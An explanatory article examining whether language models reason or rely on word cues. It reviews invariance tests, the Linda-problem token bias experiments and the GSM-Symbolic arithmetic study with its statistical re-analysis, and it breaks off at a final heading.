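# Do language models reason or follow word cues? Evidence from small wording changes in logic problems

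## What a small wording change can show about reasoning

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. Language models now answer logic problems well, but researchers disagree about how. A model might work the problem out, or it might reproduce an answer that usually goes with certain words. To tell which, researchers change a few words in a problem that don't affect its solution and see whether the model's answer changes.

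In one puzzle, someone has 25 horses and wants to find the three fastest in as few races as possible. Only five can run at a time and there is no stopwatch, so each race shows only the order of finish. The answer is seven races, as Miller and Silva explain in *Don't Hold Your Horses*. Five races give every horse one run. The last two in each drop out, because at least three horses have beaten them. A sixth race matches the five winners, and whichever horse wins it is the fastest of all. The groups whose winners finished fourth and fifth drop out entirely. So do the horses that ran behind the third-placed winner, and the third horse from the second-placed winner's group. The five horses left run a seventh race to decide second and third place.

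Changing "horses" to "bunnies" doesn't affect the argument. Yet in *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude did worse on altered versions of problems than on the originals. A model that gets the horses version right and the bunnies version wrong may have merely linked the number seven to the word "horses" without working anything out. But a single wrong answer is weak evidence of this, since a model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

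### The terms of the experiment

A cue is a word or phrase that shifts a model's answer although it doesn't affect the logic of the problem. "Horses" would be a cue if it made the answer "seven" more likely. An original problem and its reworded version form a matched pair when the same model answers both. A flip is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between the two. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jiang and colleagues use the term "token bias" when rewording a problem without changing its logic shifts the answers in a predictable direction. Flips that go both ways equally often do not count as token bias.

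The experiment is based on the principle of invariance, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed in their work on the psychology of choice. Under this principle, a rational person's preferences should not depend on how someone describes the same decision. Jiang and colleagues extend it from preferences to logic, where it means giving the same answer to problems that differ only in ways that do not matter.

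Somebody has to decide which changes should affect the answer. This is easy when the change is from horses to bunnies, but Jiang and colleagues also allow a version with thirty-six animals and six to a race. The method for finding the fastest three is the same, with six opening races, a race of winners and a final, but the answer is now eight. A model that still answers "seven" has failed to respond to a change that matters.

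A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two main ways to get one, which are prompting the model, for instance with "Let us think step by step", and training it to write the steps. A reasoning model is one trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Jiang and colleagues tested only the earlier kind of model, not reasoning models, with and without a prompt for steps.

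### What "reasoning" means in this debate

Reasoning has many definitions. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) quotes a survey by Huang and Chang that separates formal reasoning, which follows a set of rules and principles, from informal reasoning, which draws on intuition, experience and common sense. Experiments with reworded logic problems mostly concern formal reasoning, and a simple working definition is enough for them. A model reasons about a problem to the extent that its answer depends on the problem's form (what is given, what the constraints are, what the question is) and not on incidental words.

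Reasoning in this sense has nothing to do with consciousness. A pocket calculator's answer to seven times eight depends only on the numbers and the operation, and nobody concludes that the calculator has experiences. This sense also leaves aside richer understanding, such as knowing what a horse is or why anyone would race one, and the model doesn't have to work through a problem as a person would. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that researchers still disagree about whether models follow a human-like procedure, and they leave the question open.

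Invariance is not enough to show reasoning, even in this modest sense. A program that replied "seven" to every racing puzzle would treat horses and bunnies alike without solving anything. Only the version with thirty-six animals, which has a different answer, would expose it. A fair test therefore needs both changes that should leave the answer the same and changes that should alter it. Researchers were using both kinds before the current generation of models existed.

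### Word patterns in language inference

In the late 2010s, researchers commonly used natural language inference to test whether a program could draw inferences. The program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed online workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. By 2018, the best programs labeled nearly 90% of SNLI's sentence pairs correctly.

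Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier the hypothesis without the premise. It still picked the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used a negation when they needed a contradiction. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its contradiction says she is not taking money for any of them. So "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. "Sleeping" did as well, since it contradicts almost any activity.

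In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested models that saw only the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair. On six of ten datasets, the models did better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers required only that an inference depend on both sentences, and did not try to define what would count as understanding.

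These baselines show that the datasets contain a shortcut, but not whether a program that sees both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three strong programs scored 93% on the first group of SNLI questions and 73% on the second. The gap is large, but a program relying only on these cues would score far below 73% on the second group, which may also have been harder for other reasons.

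McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a test that programs would fail if they relied on a shortcut. They suspected that programs answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". It fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't entail that hypothesis. In the MultiNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the data favoured learning it. Their dataset, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs covering this rule and two narrower variants. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

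Four programs trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the pairs where the rules give the correct answer. On pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, the programs scored below 10% in most cases, though random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got every example wrong when the subject and object had swapped places. Scores this far below chance point to a misleading rule rather than random mistakes.

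Difficulty alone does not explain the programs' errors on HANS, which fell almost entirely on one half of the dataset. When McCoy and colleagues tested online workers on HANS, the workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%). HANS did seem harder for people than MultiNLI, since the workers scored 76% overall, against the 92% that another team had reported for MultiNLI. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97% on it.

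Some labels were also ambiguous. Logically, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, but a reader may well take it to imply that the actor did not. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by merging "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label.

They then added HANS-like examples to the training data, equal to about 8% of its original size, and most of the programs did very well. The earlier failures seem to have come more from the training data than from limits on what the programs could represent. However, when the researchers left some types of example out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them but scored zero on passive sentences where the entailment does hold. It may have learned a new word pattern in place of the old one.

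HANS consists of new sentences built from templates, whereas Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, started from existing test questions and had experts make small edits that usually changed the correct answer. In one example, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. Across ten datasets, programs scored lower on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which gives credit only when a program answers every question in a set of near-identical ones correctly. They acknowledged that the method can show that a program has not learned the intended distinction but cannot confirm that it has, because nobody can write out every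 nearby question.

The opposite kind of edit became a standard tool in the same year. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering for a toolkit called CheckList. One of its tests is the invariance test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes as a change to the input that preserves the correct answer and so should not change the program's answer. The bunnies are an invariance test.

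### What is no longer in dispute

This early work established that high scores can come from word patterns, but not that they always do. For current models, the claim that they always do is no longer tenable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about a problem he had posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero.

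In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians verified and simplified the argument. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version has 14,831 lines and assumes only two results from earlier work.

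Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture, so a program that repeated whatever usually appears near the words "unit distance" would have agreed with him. The model's wide reading did help. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier papers, and Bloom credits the model's patience and its familiarity with a vast range of technical tools. But a program can't combine such ideas into a new argument that holds from beginning to end just by following familiar wording.

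None of this shows how the same model would treat a textbook puzzle with one noun changed. Song and colleagues list many cases in which models gave different results for logically equivalent prompts. The open question is therefore when a model's answers depend on a problem's logical form and when they depend on its wording.

### Five explanations of a drop

Suppose a model does worse on the reworded half of a set of matched pairs. There are at least five possible explanations:

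- The model relies on cues. The familiar words produced the right answer, and without them it has no method to fall back on.
- The model reasons in a stable way and makes random slips. More of them happened to land on the reworded problems.
- The rewording made the problem harder, for example through larger numbers or longer sentences. A sound but fallible reasoner would also do worse.
- The rewording changed or blurred the meaning. Some answers marked wrong may then be right on a fair reading.
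- The model can reason, but certain words trigger the reasoning or disturb it. The method is there and does not always come into play.

One experiment can involve several of these. The horses puzzle, as Jiang and colleagues print it, begins by asking for "the fastest three" and ends by asking how many races it takes to find "the top five". A model that recognises the famous puzzle may overlook the inconsistency and answer seven. Another version has thirty-six bunnies, six to a race, and a "top six" to find. This changes the animal, the numbers and the arithmetic, and the model has to decide for itself which question it is answering.

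## Changing Linda to Bob: the 2024 token bias experiments

Most of *A Peek into Token Bias* is about a question that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, rather than the horses puzzle. The question describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement?

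Most people pick the feminist bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, put the usual share at 80 to 90%. By the rules of probability these people are wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The chance that Linda is a bank teller is the sum of two other chances:

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist)

The last term can't be negative, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Suppose she has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and, if she is one, a 90% chance of being a feminist. The chance that she is both is then 4.5%. Her student politics make the 90% believable, but even 100% would only raise the chance of both to 5%. A statement that joins two claims with "and" is a conjunction, and rating it as more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy.

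The Linda problem is famous and usually appears with its answer, so "Linda" could be a cue for "bank teller", just as "horses" could be a cue for "seven". Jiang and colleagues tested this and several related hypotheses.

### Six changes

The experiments tested nine models that were current in mid-2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Mistral Large. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them.

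The models might have seen any published puzzle, so the researchers generated new ones. For many of these, a program took a short everyday story or a CNN report and used its last sentence as one option. GPT-4 then extended that sentence with "because", "to" or "so that" to make the other option. In one story, Michelle is hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The model has to say whether she is more likely to buy food or to buy food for a particular reason. Other problems concern a patient's symptoms or a celebrity's future. The longer option always adds a claim to the shorter one, so it can never be more probable.

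The models answered each set of problems before and after a change. There were six changes:

- **A random detail replaces a tempting one.** Kai, who is passionate about his cultural heritage, is either a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also joins cultural preservation groups. In the changed version, he learns the ukulele instead. (Kai is of Pacific Islander descent, so the ukulele is perhaps not as random as intended.)
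- **Bob replaces Linda in a solved example.** The model sees one solved problem before the question it has to answer. Only the solved problem changes.
- **An ordinary name replaces a celebrity's.** Taylor Swift becomes Lauren in a question about a tour that may open with a flop.
- **Synonyms replace "all" and "some".** The original argument is that all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, and therefore some roses fade quickly. This doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. The new version drops "all" and turns "some" into "a subset of".
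- **Reputable sources vouch for the premises.** Bloomberg now reports that roses are flowers, and research from MIT supports the claim about fading.
- **The prompt includes a hint.** A weak hint names the fallacy, and a strong one explains how to avoid it.

Jiang and colleagues expected the change from Linda to Bob and the synonyms to lower scores, and the random details, ordinary names and hints to raise them. They thought the reputable sources could raise or lower scores.

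For four of the six changes, the researchers tested nine models with six prompts each, making 54 tests per change. The prompts included zero, one or three solved examples, with or without an instruction to think step by step. The Bob experiment required exactly one solved example, so it had only 18 tests, and the hint experiment had 36.

### Counting the flips

Each matched pair has one of four outcomes. The model is right both times, wrong both times, right only on the original, or right only on the changed version. Together these make a two-by-two table. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, looks only at the flips. A model that reasons soundly and slips at random should slip about equally often on either version, so its flips should split roughly evenly. This assumption of an even split is the null hypothesis. If *a* pairs are right only on the original and *b* only on the changed version,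 the test statistic is

z = (*b* − *a*) / √(*a* + *b*)

GPT-4 Turbo answered each of 500 problems twice, once after the Linda example and once after the Bob example. It got 110 right only after Linda and 13 right only after Bob. On the other 377, it was right both times or wrong both times. If a fair coin toss had decided each of the 123 differing results, about 61 or 62 would have gone each way, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The actual split gives z = −97/√123, or about −8.7, which would almost never happen by chance.

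The drop in accuracy comes from the same two numbers. Pairs without a flip add equally to both scores, so the scores differ by 97 problems out of 500, or 19.4 percentage points. McNemar's test therefore tests whether a model scores differently on the two versions. It can rule out random slips as the whole explanation, but it can't show whether the difference comes from a word cue or from harder or more confusing wording.

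The size of the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3 70B got 253 problems right only after the Linda example and 18 only after the Bob example, a fall in accuracy of 47 percentage points. Mistral Large fell by almost 54 points. GPT-4o showed no effect, with 14 flips one way and 18 the other. When it had to think step by step, the split was 64 to 22, a fall of 8.4 points. Writing out its reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o more sensitive to the example.

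Claude 3 Opus's results are harder to interpret. The model got 157 problems right only after Linda, but got 73 right only after Bob. Nearly half of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Some of this may be noise, but the paper's tables don't include a noise baseline that would show how much.

Of the 18 tests, 16 were significant after a correction for running many tests at once. So the two examples affected most of these models differently, and chance isn't a plausible explanation.

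### Bob is not just Linda with a new name

Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name "Linda", but the Bob example in their appendix changes the whole story as well as the name. Bob is 29, studied environmental science, cleans up parks at weekends and likes cycling. The options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works for one and also belongs to a local environmental group.

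The order of the options changed too. The correct answer comes first in the Linda example and second in the Bob example. Going by the appendix, it comes first in at least 400 of the 500 test problems. A model that used the shortcut of copying the answer's position from the example would therefore do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, even if both examples used the same name.

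The Linda example also shows a model that the correct option can fit the description badly, because Linda seems an unlikely bank teller. A model must choose such an option in the test problems with a tempting detail. The Bob example is less informative because a renewable energy job suits Bob well, so both of his options fit. The wording of the question also differs, with "more probable" in the Linda example and "more possible" in the Bob example.

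Changing only the name would have tested its effect much better. As a further control, *Compared to What?* (2026) compares each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. Here, that would mean rewriting Linda's story as heavily as the Bob version did, but keeping her name. If the models did just as badly on this rewrite as on the Bob version, the name would not be the cause.

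Other researchers can omit the differences when they summarise the result. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) describes it as showing that simply replacing the main noun, such as "Linda" with "Bob", makes the model fail.

The horses puzzle comes closer to a pure change of noun, since one version changes only the animals. The drops were statistically significant in that version and when the numbers changed too. However, the paper shows them only in small plots, and the puzzle's contradictory wording makes them hard to interpret.

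### The other five changes

The appendix lists every test, and a count of the significant ones gives the following picture.

| Change | Matched pairs | Significant tests | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random detail for tempting one | 400 | 51 of 54 | Better |
| Bob for Linda in the example | 500 | 16 of 18 | Worse |
| Ordinary name for celebrity | 100 | 19 of 54 | Better |
| Synonyms for "all" and "some" | 200 | 23 of 54 | Worse |
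| Reputable sources added | 200 | 36 of 54 | Worse in 16, better in 20 |
| Hints added | 800 | 36 of 36 | Better |

In the main text, Jiang and colleagues write that the celebrity results led them to reject all the null hypotheses, but their table shows rejections in only 19 of 54 tests. Thirteen of those come from the 18 tests whose prompts included no solved example, so the effect largely faded when the prompt included one. The effect may still be real, because the results lean in the predicted direction in 47 of the 54 tests, and with only 100 problems a small effect can easily fall short of significance. But all 54 tests use the same 100 problems, so they are not independent evidence.

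The text also describes the synonyms as harmful in most cases, with Llama 3 70B as the exception. In the table, however, fewer than half of the tests were significant, and Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet also had no significant drops. Mistral Large, by contrast, solved 48 of the 200 problems only in the old wording and none only in the new. When told to think step by step, Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the new wording, solving 20 problems only in that version and one only in the old. The researchers set up this test to detect only drops, so the improvement counted as no effect.

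"A subset of" is also not an exact synonym for "some". In logic, "some roses" means at least one rose, but in mathematics a subset can be empty. If an empty subset counts, "a subset of roses fade quickly" is always true, and the conclusion follows after all. Few readers would take the sentence that way, and nothing suggests that the models did. But in everyday English, "a subset of" also sounds more technical than "some" and suggests a definite group, so at least part of the drop could come from the odd wording.

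Adding reputable sources lowered GPT-4o's accuracy but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's. With no solved example, GPT-4o got 63 problems right only without the sources and 2 right only with them, a fall of about 30 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding counts were 1 and 33. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models generally trust the argument more when a respected name appears in it. That fits GPT-4o's result, but their table shows more significant improvements than significant drops.

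Adding sources also makes the problem longer, which could change the answers by itself. To avoid this, the researchers ran a second comparison in which they replaced the respected names with dubious ones, such as the *Daily Rumor* and an anonymous blog, so that both versions cited sources. The models did significantly better with the dubious sources in 25 of the 54 tests and significantly worse in none. When shown three solved examples first, GPT-4o got 33 problems right only with the dubious sources and 2 right only with the respected ones.

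This is probably the paper's best evidence of a cue, since the two versions have the same structure and about the same length. But the question was whether the argument is "logically sound", which in logic textbooks means that it is valid and has true premises. A bad source is a reason to doubt a premise, so a model that was unsure whether the argument was valid had some reason to lean towards "no". Asking whether the conclusion follows from the premises would have avoided this ambiguity.

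The hints helped in every test, which is unsurprising. The strong hint for the Linda-type problems ends with an instruction to "consistently choose the option involving a single event", which is the answer. A student who scores 70% in an exam can reason and would still benefit from hints, which counts against the paper's premise that a genuine reasoner doesn't need them.

The more informative result comes from the weak hint, which identifies the question as a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy without explaining the fallacy. With this hint and no solved example, GPT-4o correctly answered 262 problems that it got wrong without the hint, and missed only 8 that it had got right. The model had apparently learned something useful about the fallacy but had not been using it. This fits better with the idea that certain words trigger a method the model already has than with the idea that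 it has no method at all.

### What people mean by "probable"

Tversky and Kahneman's result has an old rival explanation that also applies to the models. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that many people who choose the feminist bank teller reason well but interpret the question differently. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. Linda's description is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, because the answer would be the same for anybody. People who assume the description is relevant may therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible, given what you know about her", which makes the feminist bank teller a sensible choice.

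Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them rated the conjunction above one of its parts. The students then explained "probability", as the problem used it, to an imagined person who didn't know the German word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. The most common one was "possibility", which is very close to the wording of the Bob example. Changing "probable" to "possible" may therefore have moved the example towards the non-mathematical reading.

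In another experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for her description before the question about probability. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. In a third experiment, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, and none made the error.

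Kahneman and Tversky explained results of this last kind differently, arguing that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Estimating numbers also seems to produce fewer errors than ranking statements, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed roughly 30 of the 70 or so points between the usual versions to this difference. The two camps later ran experiments together, in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001). The meaning of "and" is also open to dispute, as the title of *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) suggests. For example, "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that everyone invited was both.

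A model that learned English from people may well have picked up the same readings. With no solved example in the prompt, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to at least 360 of the 400 problems with a tempting detail, which is about the human error rate on Linda. It answered the same 360 correctly when the detail was random. It was evidently choosing the more plausible story, but it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether that is bad reasoning or a different understanding of "likely".

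After three solved examples, the difference almost disappeared. GPT-4o was almost always right on both versions, and in only one of 400 pairs did it get one version right and the other wrong. It may have learned from the examples which sense of "likely" applied, but it may also have learned to pick the shorter option.

### The shorter option is always right

In every Linda-type problem, the shorter option is correct. Arguments like the one about roses all have the same invalid form, so the correct answer to each is "no". A program that always chose the shorter option and always answered "no" would score 100% without reading the stories. Its answers would never flip when the wording changed, so it would pass as a genuine reasoner on every test in the paper.

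A model that always gave the wrong answer would show no flips, just like one that always gave the right answer. Llama 2 70B, given no solved example, had no flips in 200 pairs when synonyms replaced "all" and "some", and none when Bloomberg and MIT appeared, so McNemar's test showed no sign of token bias. But when dubious sources replaced the respected ones, the model got 19 more problems right. It must have been getting those 19 wrong in the earlier versions, most likely because it was answering "yes" to everything.

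Flips in a model's answers do not necessarily show how it handles logic either. If a respected source makes the model more likely to answer "yes" and a dubious one makes it more likely to answer "no", the model will seem to get better or worse at logic when only its preference for one answer has changed.

Changing "and" to "or" in the Linda-type problems would have helped, because a program that always picks the shorter option would then fail. Linda is at least as likely to be a bank teller or a feminist as to be a bank teller, so the longer option could not be the less probable one.

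Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) built a similar test in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, with 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One valid inference is that if Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at a party, then Savir will probably be there. But if each will probably be there, it doesn't follow that both probably will. If each independently has a 60% chance of attending, the chance that both attend is 36%. The researchers also asked each question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that" instead of "Is it true that", which reverses the correct answer.

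The main score, called the floor, is the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "yes" is correct and one for questions where "no" is. A program that always gives the same answer gets 0, and one that guesses at random gets about 0.5. The smallest Qwen 3 model was right on 54.8% of all questions, which looks slightly better than guessing, but its floor was below 0.1 because it answered "yes" almost every time.

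Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.570. Only 10 models pass when the negated questions are left out, so confusing negatives are not the main reason so few pass. However, Hasan and colleagues switched off chain of thought wherever they could, so the scores mostly describe models answering immediately and are a poor guide to what the same models can do when they work through a problem first.

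Jiang and colleagues' data support their conclusion that models do not always apply reasoning consistently. Their stronger conclusion, that models primarily rely on token bias, would require ruling out effects from the order of the options, the change of story and the fixed answers. They also argue that failing some of the tests is enough to show that a model is not a genuine reasoner, even if it does nearly perfectly on others. That standard would also exclude most people, since most get the Linda problem wrong.

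### Newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 revisit the conjunction fallacy, though none of those discussed below repeats the Linda-to-Bob experiment. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5's probability judgements with a large set of human ones, looking for conjunction fallacies among other errors, and found GPT-5 more coherent than the people. But according to Hasan and colleagues, that study asked for numerical ratings in a single fixed format, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would remain coherent if the wording changed.

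Names alone now seem to matter little, at least in unfamiliar problems. Hasan and colleagues compared names from seven national groups with the letters X and Y. For 23 of the 29 models, the largest difference was at most 4.7 points. Changing the party to a meeting or a celebration shifted the average model's accuracy by 3.4 points. Rewording the question had a much larger effect. Accuracy across all models was 58% on questions beginning "Is it false that" and 29% on those beginning "Does it not follow that". People often use the second phrase to invite agreement, so some of these errors may again come from how the question was interpreted. Savir's party is not a textbook problem, so the small effect of names here doesn't rule out a special effect of "Linda".

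*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original Linda problem correctly in all 500 trials. When the problem described another person with the same kind of occupation and activist group as Linda, it was wrong in all 500 trials, with an average confidence of about 95%.

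This experiment deals with two of the weaknesses of the 2024 experiments. The researchers put the options in both orders, and the order never changed Jev's choice in either problem. Asking 500 times rules out random variation. But the 500 identical answers are evidence about only one question, and the new version may have differed from the Linda problem in some way that mattered.

Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev chose the wrong option in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine of the scenarios and always right on eleven, so its correct answers are not limited to the famous problem. In two scenarios, its accuracy was 0% with one option first and 100% with the other first. The scenarios differed in subject, plausibility, grammar and language, so it is hard to say why Jev failed on the nine and succeeded on the eleven. The researchers say that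 their results do not establish that Jev memorised the Linda problem. Jev is built for quick decisions, and a model that works through the problem in writing might do much better.

However, a model can work through the problem and still get it wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains an altered Linda problem whose description adds that she is active in the feminist movement. The options are now that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, so "bank teller" is wrong and the problem is trivial. The paper reproduces the solution by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, as an example of "reasoning delirium". Avena, Bet and Busoni disguised well-known probability puzzles in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), and the performance of eight models dropped by more than 20%.

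## GSM-Symbolic: a reported drop and its re-analysis

In 2024, researchers at Apple changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic word problems and tested 25 language models on them. They concluded that the models could not reason logically and instead tried to copy steps from their training data. This is the best-known claim that such changes expose a lack of reasoning. It spread widely on social media, and other researchers have since re-examined it unusually closely. Word problems are also a good place to look for reliance on cues, because solving one means turning a story into a few sums, and the names in the story don't affect the sums.

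### One question, fifty versions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is based on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic questions that developers often use to compare models. Because the questions are public, a high score might partly reflect memorization.

In one GSM8K question, the toys for a nephew include 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The tube therefore holds 62 − 48 = 14 balls. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this question into a template, with blanks for the names and numbers and a permitted range for each number. In one version, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, so the tube holds 90 balls.

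GSM-Symbolic turned 100 questions into templates and filled in each one 50 times, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions each. Before every question, the model saw eight solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. Nearly all the models were set to always pick the most probable next token, so repeating a question word for word should have produced the same answer.

Two changes went beyond names and numbers. The first made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In the hardest version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18.

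The other change added a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the set of problems with such clauses GSM-NoOp, because the added clause requires no operation.

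These are the scores of four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added to the problem | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers did not change GPT-4o's score, but the irrelevant clause lowered it by 32 points. The smaller models scored lower after every change.

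Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. When only the names changed (people, places, foods and currencies), most models' average scores stayed close to their scores on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered the averages more, and changing both lowered them further. The researchers still found it "striking and concerning" that scores changed at all when only the names did, because a child who understood the arithmetic would not be confused by a new name.

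### How far chance can move a score

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov answered the paper in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published by a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. They asked how much the scores would vary if a model had a fixed chance of getting each question right. The number of correct answers out of *N* then has a standard deviation of

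√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions. If that was its true rate, the standard deviation on 100 questions is √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8 questions. Scores anywhere from 75 to 90 would be unremarkable, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically lie about 17 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a gap of around 15 points for this model and treated it as a sign of fragile reasoning.

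The same calculation applies to the drop. The 50 new tests estimate the model's average quite well, but there is only one set of original questions. A model with a true rate of 82.1% would score 88 or better on such a set roughly one time in twelve. This slightly overstates the role of chance because it treats all questions as equally hard, when a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. Using the observed standard deviation across the 50 tests, about 3.4, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty. Phi-3.5-mini's drop is therefore suggestive, but weak evidence on its own.

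Longer problems also produced more varied scores, which Mirzadeh and colleagues read as a sign that the models were finding it harder to match patterns. But a model's scores will vary more if its accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for any reason, because their variance is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy, and this is largest when *p* is one half.

Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. To avoid counting related models as separate evidence, they then compared seven models from different families and found weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 in a two-sided test of the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest).

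Two of those four significant results look unreliable. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results table, five pairs of closely related models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions, which suggests that somebody copied rows or ran one model twice. Gemma 7B is in one of these pairs. Its score apparently fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, but the other model in the pair, which started from 33.0%, also has 25.6%. Llama 3 8B, the only model that seemed to improve, is in another pair.

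In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who truly understands a question gets every renamed version right, rather than having a fixed chance of success, and that a solver who can't do the original gets every renamed version wrong. Gemma 2 9B did not behave this way when only the names changed.

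They have a point, because chance in the usual sense plays little part when a model always picks its most probable token, so some of Gemma's answers must have depended on the names. But the average score with new names stayed close to the original, which suggests little token bias. The standard also doesn't allow for slips. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people make them too, though they think this is very rare in simple sums on paper.

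### Bigger numbers

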